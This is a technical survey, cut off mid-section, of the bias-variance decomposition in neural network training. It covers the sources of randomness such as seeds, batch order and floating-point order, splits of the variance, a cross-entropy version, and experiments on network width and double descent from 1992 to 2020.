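# Sources of variance in neural network training and the bias-variance decomposition

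## Bias, variance and what is random when a network is trained

The bias-variance decomposition is a statistical identity that splits the expected error of a learning method into bias, variance and noise. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions from many repetitions of learning. Variance measures how far single repetitions scatter around that average, and noise is the unpredictability of the target itself. In the classical form, which reached neural network research in 1992, each repetition uses a fresh sample of data and nothing else changes. But training a neural network involves other random choices, including the starting weights and the order of examples, so two networks trained on the same data usually disagree on some inputs. Since the late 2010s, researchers have measured this extra variance, split it into parts, and used the parts to explain why test error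 can rise and then fall again as networks grow.

### Training, test error and squared loss

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given an input x, such as a photograph, it returns a prediction f(x), which may be a single number or a list of probabilities. A training set pairs inputs with labels, which are the outputs the network should give. To train the network, a program sets the weights to random starting values, runs a small batch of examples through the network, scores the predictions with a loss function and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats this with the next batch until it has gone through the whole training set, usually many times. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent.

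The standard loss for a numerical target is squared loss, (y − f(x))², where y is the label. Training error is the average loss over the training set, and test error is the average loss over new examples from the same population. People care about test error because a flexible enough network can reach zero training error by fitting every chance detail of its training set and still predict new cases poorly.

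### The classical decomposition

Some test error is unavoidable. If the same input can come with different labels, the best possible prediction under squared loss is the average label for that input, call it g(x), and even that prediction misses by the scatter of the labels around it. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, started from this fact and asked how far a learned predictor f(x) lies from g(x), averaged over all the training sets of one fixed size that the population could supply. Write E for an average and f̄(x) for the average prediction over all those training sets. Then

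E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(y − g(x))²] + (f̄(x) − g(x))² + E[(f(x) − f̄(x))²]

The left side is the expected test error at x. The right side is the sum of the irreducible noise, the bias and the variance, in that order. Bias here means the squared gap between f̄ and g; many papers use the word for the unsquared gap and write this term as bias². The last two terms come from writing f − g as (f − f̄) + (f̄ − g), squaring it and taking the average. The cross term vanishes because f − f̄ averages to zero.

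Suppose a network is trained three times and predicts 2, 4 and 6 for an input whose true value is 5, with no noise in the label. The average prediction is 4, so the squared bias is (4 − 5)² = 1. The predictions differ from their average by 2, 0 and 2, so the variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 8/3. The squared errors of the three networks are 9, 1 and 1, and their mean is 11/3, which equals 1 + 8/3. If test labels scattered around 5 with a variance of 1/2, the expected error would be 1/2 higher, and the squared bias and variance would not change.

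This sum treats the three runs as all the runs there could be. In an experiment they are a small sample, so dividing by three understates the variance. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) apply the standard correction by dividing by the number of runs minus one. They then subtract the variance from the error to get the squared bias. With the numbers above, this gives a variance of 4 and a squared bias of −1/3. A square can't be negative, but estimates from a few runs can be rough enough to produce such a value.

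Geman and colleagues illustrate bias and variance with a hundred noisy points along a smooth curve, where the noise has standard deviation 0.2. A predictor that passes through every point has no bias at those points, but it fits the noise too, so its variance there equals the noise variance, 0.04. A predictor that ignores the data and always returns the same fixed curve has no variance, and its bias is the difference between that curve and the true one. The identity does not require one term to rise when the other falls, although Geman and colleagues expected variance to rise with network size.

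The size of each term also depends on what one averages over. Suppose the earlier predictions of 2, 4 and 6 came from one training set and three seeds, where a seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. If only the first seed is ever used, the prediction is always 2, so the variance is 0 and the bias is 9. With either of the other seeds, the variance is also 0 and the bias is 1. The average of the three biases is 11/3, the same as the earlier total of bias and variance. Holding a source of randomness fixed therefore moves its contribution to the error from variance to bias.

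Theoretical analyses can treat the training inputs as random or fixed. In a random-design analysis, both inputs and labels vary between training sets, while in a fixed-design analysis only the label noise varies. Yang and colleagues point out that fixed design tends to give a larger bias and a smaller variance. They add that experimenters can seldom estimate these fixed-design values on real data, because they lack a second set of labels with independent noise for the same inputs. Yang and colleagues also count the noise in the test labels as part of the bias. Because of such choices, two papers can both be correct and still report different bias curves for the same kind of model.

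### The sources of randomness

| Source | What differs between two trainings | In the classical average? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of inputs | Which examples from the population end up in the training set | Yes |
| Label noise | Which training labels are off, and by how much | Yes |
| Initial weights | The random starting values | No |
| Batch order | The order in which examples reach the network | No |
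| Data augmentation | Random changes to each example, such as crops and left-right flips of images | No |
| Dropout | Which units of the network the program switches off at each step | No |
| Floating-point order | The order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers | No |

The first two rows are properties of the training set. Neal (2019) notes in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* that the training set is the only random quantity in the traditional account. Noise in the test labels is the irreducible term, while noise in the training labels adds to the variance because it makes the learned function vary from one training set to the next.

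Other kinds of model have additional sources of randomness. Image generators trained by flow matching learn to turn random noise into pictures, and their loss uses fresh noise at every training step. *The FID Lottery* (2026) treats this noise as a third source, alongside initial weights and data order.

*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) follows earlier work in sorting the sources outside the data into two kinds. Algorithmic sources, such as initial weights, batch order, augmentation and dropout, are random by design because the randomness helps training. Implementation-level sources come from the hardware and software, for instance from parallel computation, rounding, and libraries that choose among several routines for the same operation. A seed controls the algorithmic sources but not the implementation-level ones. If each algorithmic source has its own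 seed, one can vary the initial weights, for example, while keeping everything else the same. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) uses this protocol.

Rounding explains the last row of the table. Computers store most numbers with a limited count of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in the first rounding, whereas 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many parallel workers, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) traces differences between runs to the order in which the partial sums are added. The developers of PyTorch, a software library for training networks, also warn that its interchangeable routines for attention, a core operation in language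 models, add in different orders and may not give exactly the same results.

No seed controls this randomness. Summers and Dinneen could only switch it off, which reduced speed by about 15 percent in the Nvidia library they tested. The randomness had a tiny effect on a single operation, a difference of 0.003 percent in one test.

### Splitting the variance in two

Once a second source of randomness is in play, the total variance has to be shared out somehow. The usual tool is the law of total variance. Let S stand for the training set and R for all the other random choices:

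Var(f) = Eₛ[Varᵣ(f | S)] + Varₛ(Eᵣ[f | S])

The first term is the variance of the predictions across repeated training runs on a fixed training set, averaged over training sets. The second term takes the mean prediction over the runs on each training set and measures how much that mean varies across training sets. Neal calls the first term variance due to optimisation and the second variance due to sampling.

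In a small example, training set A gives predictions of 2 and 4 with two different seeds, and training set B gives 5 and 9 with the same seeds. The variances within the sets are 1 and 4, so the first term, their average, is 2.5. The means are 3 and 7, and their variance is 4. The total, 6.5, is the variance of all four numbers. Grouping by seed first would attribute 4.25 to the data instead of 4, a difference that is small here but can be larger. In late 2020, a symmetric decomposition resolved the ambiguity over which grouping to use.

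An ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained on the same data from different seeds. Averaging over k independent seeds divides the first term of the law of total variance by k and leaves the second unchanged, which is why Neal can describe the second term as the variance of an infinitely large ensemble. Bagging averages models trained on different samples of the data, which in practice are usually resamples of a single training set. It is therefore also meant to reduce the variance that comes from the data.

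Much of the work on these terms concerns how they change with model size. The interpolation threshold is the size at which a model can first fit its training data exactly, and larger models are called over-parameterised. In double descent, as model size increases, test error falls, rises to a peak near this threshold, and then falls again.

### The version for cross-entropy

Classifiers and language models rarely train on squared loss. They output a probability for each class, or for each possible next word, and their usual loss is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. Heskes (1998), in *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Likelihood-Based Estimators*, derived the matching decomposition. It measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, K(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(q/p), with the sum running over the classes. The divergence is zero when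 the distributions q and p agree, and large when p puts little probability where q puts a lot. With q for the true class probabilities and p for the network's,

E[cross-entropy] = H(q) + K(q ‖ p̄) + E[K(p̄ ‖ p)]

The entropy H(q) = −Σ q log q is the noise, the middle term the bias, and the last term, an average divergence, the variance. The unfamiliar part is the central prediction p̄, which is a normalised geometric mean:

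p̄ = exp(E[log p]) / Z

This means averaging the logarithms of the predicted probabilities over trainings, exponentiating, and dividing by the constant Z that makes the results add up to one. For two classes this amounts to averaging the log-odds.

Suppose there are two classes, and two training runs give the correct one probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The odds are 1 and 9, and their geometric mean is 3, so the central prediction is 0.75, whereas the ordinary average is 0.70. The label is certain, so there is no noise. The bias is −log 0.75 = 0.2877 and the variance is 0.1116. They add up to 0.3993, which is the mean of the two networks' losses, 0.6931 and 0.1054.

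Heskes used the geometric mean instead of the ordinary average because he wanted a variance that does not depend on the correct class. Taking logarithms in the formula for p̄ shows that the networks' average loss exceeds the loss of p̄ by −log Z, whichever class is correct, and −log Z is exactly the average divergence of the networks from p̄. An earlier proposal by David Wolpert kept the ordinary average, and its variance term changes with the label. One drawback of the geometric mean, which Heskes acknowledges, is that if a single training run assigns a class probability zero, the central prediction does too.

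Squared loss and cross-entropy both belong to a family called the Bregman divergences. Each divergence is defined by a strictly convex function F, and the divergence between x and y is the height of F at x above the tangent to F at y. Choosing F(x) = x² gives squared loss, and choosing negative entropy gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. David Pfau derived the three-term decomposition for the whole family in a 2013 note on his website, which later papers on neural networks cite widely. In the version reissued in 2025, *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, Pfau describes the result as already known and his contribution as a clear standalone derivation. *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (2022) explains the central prediction as an ordinary average taken in transformed coordinates and then converted back. For cross-entropy, the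 transformation is essentially the logarithm.

Neal wrongly states that cross-entropy has no clean bias-variance decomposition; Heskes had published one two decades earlier. The statement does hold for zero-one loss, which scores an answer as right or wrong. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proved that among continuous losses that are zero only when the prediction equals the label, only Bregman divergences and versions of them under a change of coordinates decompose cleanly, and that zero-one loss and absolute error do not. Classification accuracy, which most experiments on image classifiers report, therefore has no exact decomposition into bias and variance. Neal instead bounds the classification error by four times the squared-error risk, so low bias and variance in the predicted scores still limit how often the classifier is wrong.

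## 1992 to 2019: from one source of variance to two

### The 1992 experiments

The claim that larger networks have higher variance came from a general argument about flexible learners. A method that can represent many functions relies on the data to choose among them, so accidents of the particular sample affect the choice. Geman and colleagues wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". On this view, only a much larger training set can make both small at once, and they thought hard problems, such as reading any legible handwriting, would need impossibly large ones.

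To illustrate the argument, they measured bias and variance for three methods. Nearest-neighbour regression predicts the average label of the k closest training examples. Kernel regression averages all the labels but gives closer examples more weight. The third was a neural network with one hidden layer of units between the input and the output. The number of units in that layer is the network's width.

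One task used points in a rectangle that a sine curve cuts into two classes, with labels 0.9 and −0.9. In a noisy version, Geman and colleagues shifted each point at random before looking up its class, so points near the curve could get either label. Because they built the task, they knew the correct average label at every point. They drew 100 training sets of 100 points, trained a model on each, and computed the bias and variance at each point from the 100 predictions.

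For nearest neighbours, a larger k raised the bias and lowered the variance. Two or three neighbours gave the lowest error on the clean task, and eight or nine on the noisy one. Geman and colleagues reported that adding hidden units to a network lowered the bias and raised the variance. A network with 15 hidden units did best on the clean task, and one with a single hidden unit did best on the noisy task. With five hidden units on the noisy task, the variance was about 0.13 and the bias about 0.05, so most of the avoidable error came from differences between the trained networks.

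The other task gave less tidy results. It used 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people, stored as 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white images. Geman and colleagues flipped each pixel with probability 0.2 to make the digits harder to read. They kept 600 images for testing and drew every training set of 200 from the other 600. Any two training sets therefore shared a third of their images on average, which made the trained models somewhat more alike than if the samples had been independent. Nearest neighbours and kernel regression again gave clear trade-off curves. Because networks took much longer to train, the researchers used 50 training sets at most widths and only ten at the largest, 24 hidden units.

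Geman and colleagues wrote that networks followed the expected basic trend, with bias falling and variance rising as they added hidden units. But the variance dipped at the largest widths, which they attributed to "convergence issues" and perhaps to their decision to stop training early. In a network with four hidden units, bias fell and variance rose as training went on. The test error was lowest after about 100 steps, although the fit to the training data was still improving. They therefore picked the number of steps that gave the lowest total error for each width. This makes the comparison across widths hard to interpret, because the networks differ in training time as well as size, and longer training can raise the variance by itself.

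They also noticed that the training set did not fully determine what a network learned. They compared this to fitting a polynomial with a higher degree than the number of data points. Many such curves pass through all the points, and which one is found can depend on the algorithm and its starting point. Their networks started from small random weights, but they do not state whether they drew new ones for every training set. If they did, the variance they report includes the effect of initialisation; otherwise, that effect is part of the bias. Either way, they had a single figure for variance and could not tell how much of it came from the data.

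### How the trade-off entered textbooks

Neal traces the idea of a trade-off back to the statistician Ulf Grenander, who in the early 1950s described it as an "uncertainty principle". It was in a statistics textbook by 1990, and Geman and colleagues then popularized it in machine learning. Neal lists seven textbooks, published between 1990 and 2016, that teach it. In one of them, Gareth James and co-authors state as a general rule that variance rises and bias falls as methods become more flexible, so test error first falls and then rises.

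The rule does hold for several methods. If the training inputs are fixed, the variance of nearest-neighbour regression is proportional to 1/k, and the variance of ordinary linear regression is proportional to the number of parameters. Experimenters had also found trade-offs in smoothing splines and decision trees of different sizes. For neural networks, much of the support came from upper bounds on the test error, which grow with the number of weights. Neal objects that an upper bound can grow while the error does not.

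Neal also re-examined the 1992 curves. He points out that the variance of the networks falls over roughly the last two thirds of the plotted widths in the digit experiment, and is already falling between 7 and 15 hidden units in the clean version of the sine-curve task. He concludes that there was never strong evidence for a trade-off in network width. This seems right for those two experiments, but Geman and colleagues did find more variance with 15 hidden units than with one on the noisy version of the sine-curve task.

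By 2015, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues had found that the test error of networks with one hidden layer fell with width and then levelled off, without going back up. That result cast doubt on the trade-off but did not settle the matter, because test error can fall while variance rises. Neal's counterexample is boosting, a method that builds a predictor by adding up many weak ones. In 2003, Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu showed that the variance of boosting can keep growing with every round, by ever smaller amounts, while the test error goes down because the bias falls faster. Finding out whether variance rises with width therefore required measuring the variance itself.

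### Measuring two parts of the variance

Neal, Mittal and colleagues made those measurements in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018, revised 2019). As far as they knew, nobody had published any for neural networks since 1992. They trained fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Each network had one hidden layer and was trained without dropout, data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

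The experiments used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They also used a subset of 100 MNIST images and a regression task with 80 noisy points along a sine curve. Training on MNIST ran for 500 passes through the full data or 10,000 passes through the small subset, generally continuing long after the networks had classified every training image correctly.

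Nobody can draw fresh training sets from the population behind MNIST, so Neal and colleagues used the bootstrap. They made 50 new training sets by sampling examples from the original set with replacement, and trained a network of each width on every set. A bootstrap set of the original size repeats some examples and leaves out about 37 percent of the originals. All 50 sets also share the peculiarities of the original sample, so the method only approximates the variance across independent training sets. To compute the bias, they used the test labels in place of the unknown average label, so their bias estimate includes noise in the test labels.

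To split the variance by the law of total variance, they trained 100 networks at each width, using ten seeds for each of ten draws of the training set. They first called the part that comes from the seeds "variance due to initialisation", then renamed it "variance due to optimisation" in the revision. This part also includes any joint effect of data and seed, because the split depends on the order of averaging. Later critics took up this point.

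Ten seeds are few for this purpose, because an average over ten networks still contains a tenth of the optimisation variance, which inflates an uncorrected estimate of the sampling variance. If the true values were 0.10 for optimisation and 0.02 for sampling, the uncorrected sampling estimate would be 0.03. This inflation shrinks as optimisation variance falls, so it could hide some growth in sampling variance, but it couldn't cause the fall in optimisation variance itself.

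On every data set, bias and total variance both decreased as the networks became wider. On CIFAR10 and SVHN, the variance due to optimisation was substantial in networks too small to fit the training data, and decreased steadily with width beyond that size. The variance due to sampling rose slowly and then levelled off. In the widest networks it made up most of the total variance, which was by then much smaller. An earlier version of the paper had described the variance due to sampling as roughly constant. The revised description is partly consistent with the classical view, because this variance does rise with width at first.

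For the regression task, Neal and colleagues plotted the functions that 100 networks learned at each of several widths between 5 and 10,000 hidden units. The curves became more alike as the width increased, and they resembled one another much more at 1,000 and 10,000 units than at 15. Textbook drawings of overfitting, by contrast, show a large model as a curve that swings wildly from point to point.

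### Step size, optimisers and depth

The decline in variance depends on how experimenters set the step size, which is how far each update moves the weights. For the 100-image subset, Neal and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each width on held-out data, and the variance fell as width increased. When they used a step size of 0.01 for all widths, the variance fell and then rose. They argue that a single step size suits some widths better than others, so a fair comparison gives each width its own best setting, which is also how people train networks in practice. The finding is therefore about tuned networks, and Neal and colleagues state that they don't claim a decline for every step size. For the larger data sets, they used the same step size at all widths and still found a decline, although in the earlier version they thought variance would probably rise eventually in much larger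 networks.

Another possible explanation was the batch noise in stochastic gradient descent, which many researchers suspected led training towards simpler solutions. Neal and colleagues repeated the small MNIST experiment with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples in every step, and with LBFGS, an optimiser that also estimates the curvature of the loss. Total variance fell with width in both cases, so batch noise is not necessary for the decline. They ran these checks only on the 100 images and measured only total variance, not its two parts.

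Depth gave a different trend. Neal and colleagues fixed the width at 100 units, added layers, and trained each network to the same very low training loss. In plain networks, variance rose roughly in proportion to depth, but networks with more than 20 layers took very long to train and bias did not fall steadily, which suggests that training difficulties were distorting the comparison. Adding skip connections, which let signals bypass layers, only partly helped. The cleanest results came from starting weights chosen to keep signals from growing or shrinking as they pass through the layers. With these weights, they trained networks of up to 200 layers. Bias fell steadily with depth and variance rose slowly, and test error rose by only about 0.1 percentage points between 25 and 200 layers.

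The earlier version of the paper also splits the variance into sampling and initialisation parts for networks of different depths. As depth increased, the sampling part stayed roughly constant and the initialisation part grew. Adding layers apparently makes networks with different starting weights learn more different functions, whereas adding units per layer has the opposite effect. Both changes add weights, so the number of weights can't be what determines the variance.

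### Why wider networks might vary less

Linear regression shows how variance can stop growing. Suppose a model predicts θᵀx, where θ holds N weights, and learns from m examples whose labels contain noise with variance σ². Neal and colleagues use a fixed design, in which training sets share the same inputs and differ only in their label noise. If N is no larger than m, there is normally one best fit, and the starting weights don't affect it. The variance of its predictions, averaged over the training inputs, is Nσ²/m. Each additional weight therefore adds variance, which is the classical result.

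With more weights than examples, many choices of θ fit the data exactly. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient descent can only move the weights in directions that those inputs span. In all other directions, the weights keep their random starting values. If these values have variance 1/N, the variance of the prediction at x is

Var(f(x)) = ‖P⊥x‖²/N + σ² xᵀΣ⁺x

Here P⊥x is the part of x outside the span of the training inputs. Σ is XᵀX, where the rows of X are the training inputs, and Σ⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ in the directions where this is possible. The term with P⊥ comes from initialisation and the term with σ² comes from label noise.

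At the training inputs, the initialisation term is zero and the noise term averages rσ²/m, where r is the number of independent directions among those inputs and can't exceed m. With 100 examples and r as large as possible, the average variance is σ²/2 for a model with 50 weights and σ² for one with 100 or 1,000. At new inputs the noise term can be much larger, especially when N is close to m, because Σ then tends to have some very small eigenvalues, whose inverses are very large.

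To extend the argument to networks, Neal and colleagues assume that only a few directions in weight space matter for the task. They also assume that training leaves the weights unchanged in all other directions, and that in the directions that matter it reaches the same values from every starting point. The starting weights are again Gaussian with variance 1/N, and moving the weights in the other directions changes the prediction by at most L times the distance moved. Under these assumptions, the initialisation variance is at most a constant times L²/N, so it goes to zero as the network grows, provided L grows more slowly than √N. The sampling variance depends on N only through the number of relevant directions, so it stays constant if that number does.

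Neal and colleagues call these assumptions strong and cite some support for them. In one study, the number of directions needed to learn a task was about the same for networks of different sizes. In another, much of the training took place in a small subspace that changed little over time. But assuming that every initialization leads to the same relevant weights comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it excludes the case in which different initial weights produce importantly different solutions. This assumption holds exactly for linear regression but is a guess for a network whose hidden layer changes during training. In the earlier version, they also suggested that the assumptions may become less accurate as networks get deeper, which would fit their results on depth.

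### How fast the fluctuations shrink

The bound gives little information about the actual rate of decline, because L is unknown. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, estimated that rate for fully connected networks with several hidden layers. They kept the training set fixed and varied only the starting weights, so the average prediction f̄ is an average over starting weights, and its error includes the error that comes from having this particular training set.

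Their argument uses the neural tangent kernel, a function of two inputs:

Θ(x, x′) = Σₖ (∂f(x)/∂θₖ)(∂f(x′)/∂θₖ)

The sum runs over all the weights θₖ. The kernel measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the prediction at x. Jacot and others had shown in 2018 that in infinitely wide networks the kernel is the same for every random start and stays constant during training. Such a network learns like a linear model with fixed features, which is the lazy regime. In a network of finite width, the kernel differs a little from one random start to the next. Geiger and colleagues worked out the size of that difference and followed its effect through to the predictions:

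1. The kernel is a sum over units. In a layer of h units, each contributes a term of size about 1/h, and each term varies between random starts by about as much as its own size.
2. When h independent terms are added, the random variation of the sum is √h times that of one term, which gives √h × 1/h = 1/√h. The terms are in fact slightly correlated. The covariance of two units is about 1/h³, and there are about h² pairs, so together they add about 1/h to the variance of the sum. The independent terms already contribute that much, so the correlations leave the scaling unchanged.
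3. Each hidden layer connects h units to h units in the next, so at fixed depth the number of weights N grows as h². A variation of 1/√h is therefore a variation of N^(−1/4).
4. Training changes the kernel too, but only by about 1/h, or N^(−1/2). In a large network this is small compared with the variation at the start.
5. The kernel governs how the network gets from its initial function to its final one, so the final predictions inherit a random variation of the same order, N^(−1/4).

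For squared loss, a single network's expected test error exceeds that of f̄ by the variance. The variance is the square of the typical fluctuation, so it scales as (N^(−1/4))² = N^(−1/2). Multiplying the number of weights by 16 should halve the fluctuations and cut this excess error to a quarter.

In classification with two classes, the network's answer is the sign of f(x), so errors depend on the boundary where f(x) = 0. A fluctuation δf moves this boundary by about δf divided by the slope of f. Shifts in the two directions roughly balance on average, so their first-order effects on the error cancel. The remaining second-order effect is proportional to the square of the shift, and it raises the error if the boundary of f̄ is already close to the best possible one. The excess classification error should then also fall as N^(−1/2).

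The exponents apply to networks with at least two hidden layers. In networks with one hidden layer, such as those in the width experiments of Neal and colleagues, N is proportional to h. The same reasoning gives a variance that scales as 1/h, or equivalently 1/N, which matches their bound when L is constant.

Geiger and colleagues present this as a scaling argument, not a proof. One gap is that the function the network computes before training has randomness that does not shrink with width. Training removes its effect at the training points and reduces it nearby. They neglect the remaining randomness because their training set is large, but it would dominate at a large enough N. Another gap is that f̄ changes with N by an amount of order N^(−1/2). This could change the test error at the same rate as the variance does, so a decline at that rate would not prove that variance is responsible.

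### Twenty networks that separate odd from even digits

An ensemble gives a more direct test. If fluctuations from initialisation cause the excess error, averaging networks with different starting weights should remove most of it. Geiger and colleagues trained 20 networks of each size, from different starting weights, to decide whether an MNIST digit is odd or even. They used 10,000 training images and 50,000 test images, each reduced to ten numbers by principal component analysis, which summarises data by its main directions of variation.

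The average test error of single networks peaked at the interpolation threshold and then fell slowly as the networks grew. The error of the 20-network average was almost flat above the threshold. Judged by test error, then, a network just above the threshold and a much larger one have nearly the same f̄, and they differ mainly in how far single networks scatter around it. Because the training set never changed, the flat curve includes both bias and the effect of the sample. This is consistent with what Neal and colleagues found, which is that the variance from sampling levels off.

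Every training step in this experiment used all 10,000 images, with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Batch noise therefore didn't contribute to the fluctuations, and we can't tell from the results how much batch order would have added.

For single networks, Geiger and colleagues fitted the test error with the curve

ε(N) = 0.054 + 6.4 N^(−1/2) − 49 N^(−3/4)

For N = 100,000, the middle term is 6.4 × 0.00316 = 0.0202 and the last is 49 × 0.000178 = 0.0087. The predicted error is 0.054 + 0.0202 − 0.0087 = 0.0655, or about 6.6 percent, compared with 5.4 percent for an infinitely large network. For a million weights, the predicted error is 5.9 percent. The excess over the infinite-network error falls from 0.0115 to 0.0049, a factor of 2.4, whereas N^(−1/2) alone would give a factor of 3.2.

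The correction term matters because the slope of f near the boundary also changes with network size. Geiger and colleagues fitted the slope as 2.1 + 51 N^(−1/4), where N is the number of weights. At 100,000 weights, the second term, which should vanish as N grows, is 2.9, still larger than the constant 2.1. Smaller networks have steeper outputs, so a given fluctuation moves their boundary less than expected from the simple scaling. Networks of this size are still far from the limit in which the leading term alone describes the error.

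The data are consistent with the predicted exponents but don't determine them precisely. When Geiger and colleagues fitted the exponents, they got −0.42 instead of −0.5 for the gap between single networks and the ensemble, and 2.5 instead of 2 for the relation between test error and the shift of the boundary. They warn that some of these fits are rather loose because the limiting value has to be estimated at the same time. The flat ensemble curve is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on these fits.

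Geiger and colleagues also varied n, the number of networks in the average. The remaining excess error should fall as 1/n, like the variance, and the measurements agreed. Ensembles of networks just above the threshold did slightly better than ensembles of much larger networks. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this may be because the kernel changes more during training in smaller networks. If so, feature learning gives these networks a small advantage that is visible only once averaging has removed the variance.

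The effect was stronger in convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Geiger and colleagues trained 20 of them at each size on CIFAR10, this time using stochastic gradient descent with batches of 250, so batch noise may have contributed to the differences. The threshold lay just below 28 filters per layer. Single networks with 40 to 64 filters classified about 67 to 72 percent of the test images correctly, while averages of 20 such networks reached 80.5 to 80.7 percent. The widest single networks, with up to 2,048 filters, reached about 77.5 percent or slightly less. Geiger and colleagues concluded that, for a fixed computing budget, it is better to train several networks somewhat above the threshold and average them than to train one very large network.

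### Near the threshold

The N^(−1/4) law describes networks well above the interpolation threshold. Fluctuations are far larger close to the threshold, and Geiger and colleagues give a separate argument for this. Their loss penalises a training image unless the output has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. A network slightly larger than the threshold size N* can separate the two classes only by a thin margin, which they take to be proportional to N − N*. To bring the size of every output up to 1, training must scale up the whole function by a factor of about 1/(N − N*). This makes the outputs very large near the threshold, which increases the differences between networks and causes the test error to peak.

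In the MNIST experiment, the average squared output rose steeply as N approached the threshold, roughly as (N − N*)^(−2), the square of the predicted factor. Longer training made the rise sharper, as expected if a limited number of training steps cuts the rise short. Geiger and colleagues adjusted N* to get a clean power law, so the result is weaker evidence for the exponent than for the growth. The argument also depends on the loss. Earlier work on linear networks with squared loss had found that the outputs diverge where the number of weights equals the number of training examples, with a different exponent.

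## 2019 and 2020: double descent and conflicting accounts of its cause

The peak that Geiger and colleagues found at the interpolation threshold is part of a curve that Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) had already named double descent, in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They drew test error as following the textbook U up to the threshold and then falling again, typically below the bottom of the U. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites papers on such peaks from 1989 onwards, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the phenomenon back to Manfred Opper, about three decades before it became famous.

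Belkin and colleagues' clearest example was a model with N random features and only one trained layer, fitted to 10,000 MNIST digits. Test error peaked at N = 10,000, where there was one feature per training image and the model could not classify new digits. With more features, the error fell below the lowest value reached with fewer than 10,000, and the limit of infinitely many features had a lower error than any finite number.

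They also trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. Each digit has ten target outputs, so there are 40,000 numbers to fit. Test error peaked at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden units. Random forests, which average many decision trees, gave a similar curve.

In these experiments, networks below the threshold often got stuck in poor fits that depended on their random starting weights. To reduce this variation, Belkin and colleagues used the trained weights of each small network as the starting point for the next larger one. When they drew new random weights at every size instead, the results varied much more, but the peak was still visible.

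They thought people had overlooked the peak because it is narrow and because regularisation, including early stopping, flattens it. Some networks are also too small to reach it. A network may need about a billion weights to fit exactly a data set with a million images and a thousand classes, such as ImageNet, and many ImageNet models at the time had fewer.

### Double descent in deep networks

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the curve in networks that people use in practice. They varied the width of ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network with skip connections; a plain five-layer convolutional network (CNN); and a transformer (the architecture behind language models) trained to translate. They trained the ResNets for 4,000 passes through the data so that every network large enough to fit its training set did so. For 20 percent label noise,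 for example, they gave each training image a random wrong label with probability 0.2, drawing these errors once, before training.

| Data | Network and optimiser | Label noise | Peak as width grows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | 0% | No, a plateau |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | 5, 10, 15 and 20% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, stochastic gradient descent | 0% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, stochastic gradient descent | 10 and 20% | Yes |
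| CIFAR-10 | CNN, Adam | 0% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, Adam | 0, 10 and 20% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | CNN, stochastic gradient descent | 0% | Yes |
| German to English, 160,000 sentences | Transformer, Adam | 0% | Yes |
| English to French, 200,000 sentences | Transformer, Adam | 0% | Yes |

CIFAR-100 is a harder task than CIFAR-10 because it has a hundred classes instead of ten. The peaks on clean data show that double descent doesn't require artificial label noise, although noise made every peak higher. Nakkiran and colleagues regard label noise as a stand-in for anything in the target that the model can't represent. They argue that if a fixed but very complicated rule changed some labels, the changes would be indistinguishable to a network from random errors, and the peak would be identical.

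The position of the peak in test error depends on the data and the training procedure as well as the number of weights. "Deep Double Descent" defines the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches an average training error of at most ε. The paper proposes that test error behaves unusually when this number is close to the size of the training set. Label noise and data augmentation make the data harder to fit, so they move the peak towards wider networks. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so a large network's complexity can pass the size of the training set during a single run. With 20 percent label noise, the test error of a wide ResNet18 fell, rose and fell again during training.

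A larger training set also moves the peak towards wider networks, so more data can worsen performance. At some widths, transformers trained on 18,000 sentences translated worse than those trained on 4,000. The hypothesis is informal, since Nakkiran and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 by rule of thumb and don't specify how close to the threshold a model must be.

Stopping training at the best moment usually removed the peak, although it remained for ResNets on clean CIFAR-100. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping and similar practices may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally show no double descent. Double descent is easy to reproduce when networks fit noisy labels. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found it in networks learning modular arithmetic, with several optimisers, activation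 functions and noise levels.

None of this shows what causes the peak. Neal pointed out in late 2019 that all work on double descent up to then had measured only total test error. Nakkiran and colleagues had one piece of evidence that variance was the cause. When they combined the predictions of five ResNet18s by vote, test error fell most near the threshold. But each network had its own draw of label noise as well as its own training run, so the improvement could have come from averaging out the effects of either.

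### Random-feature regression

Most of the theory from this period concerns a model simple enough to solve:

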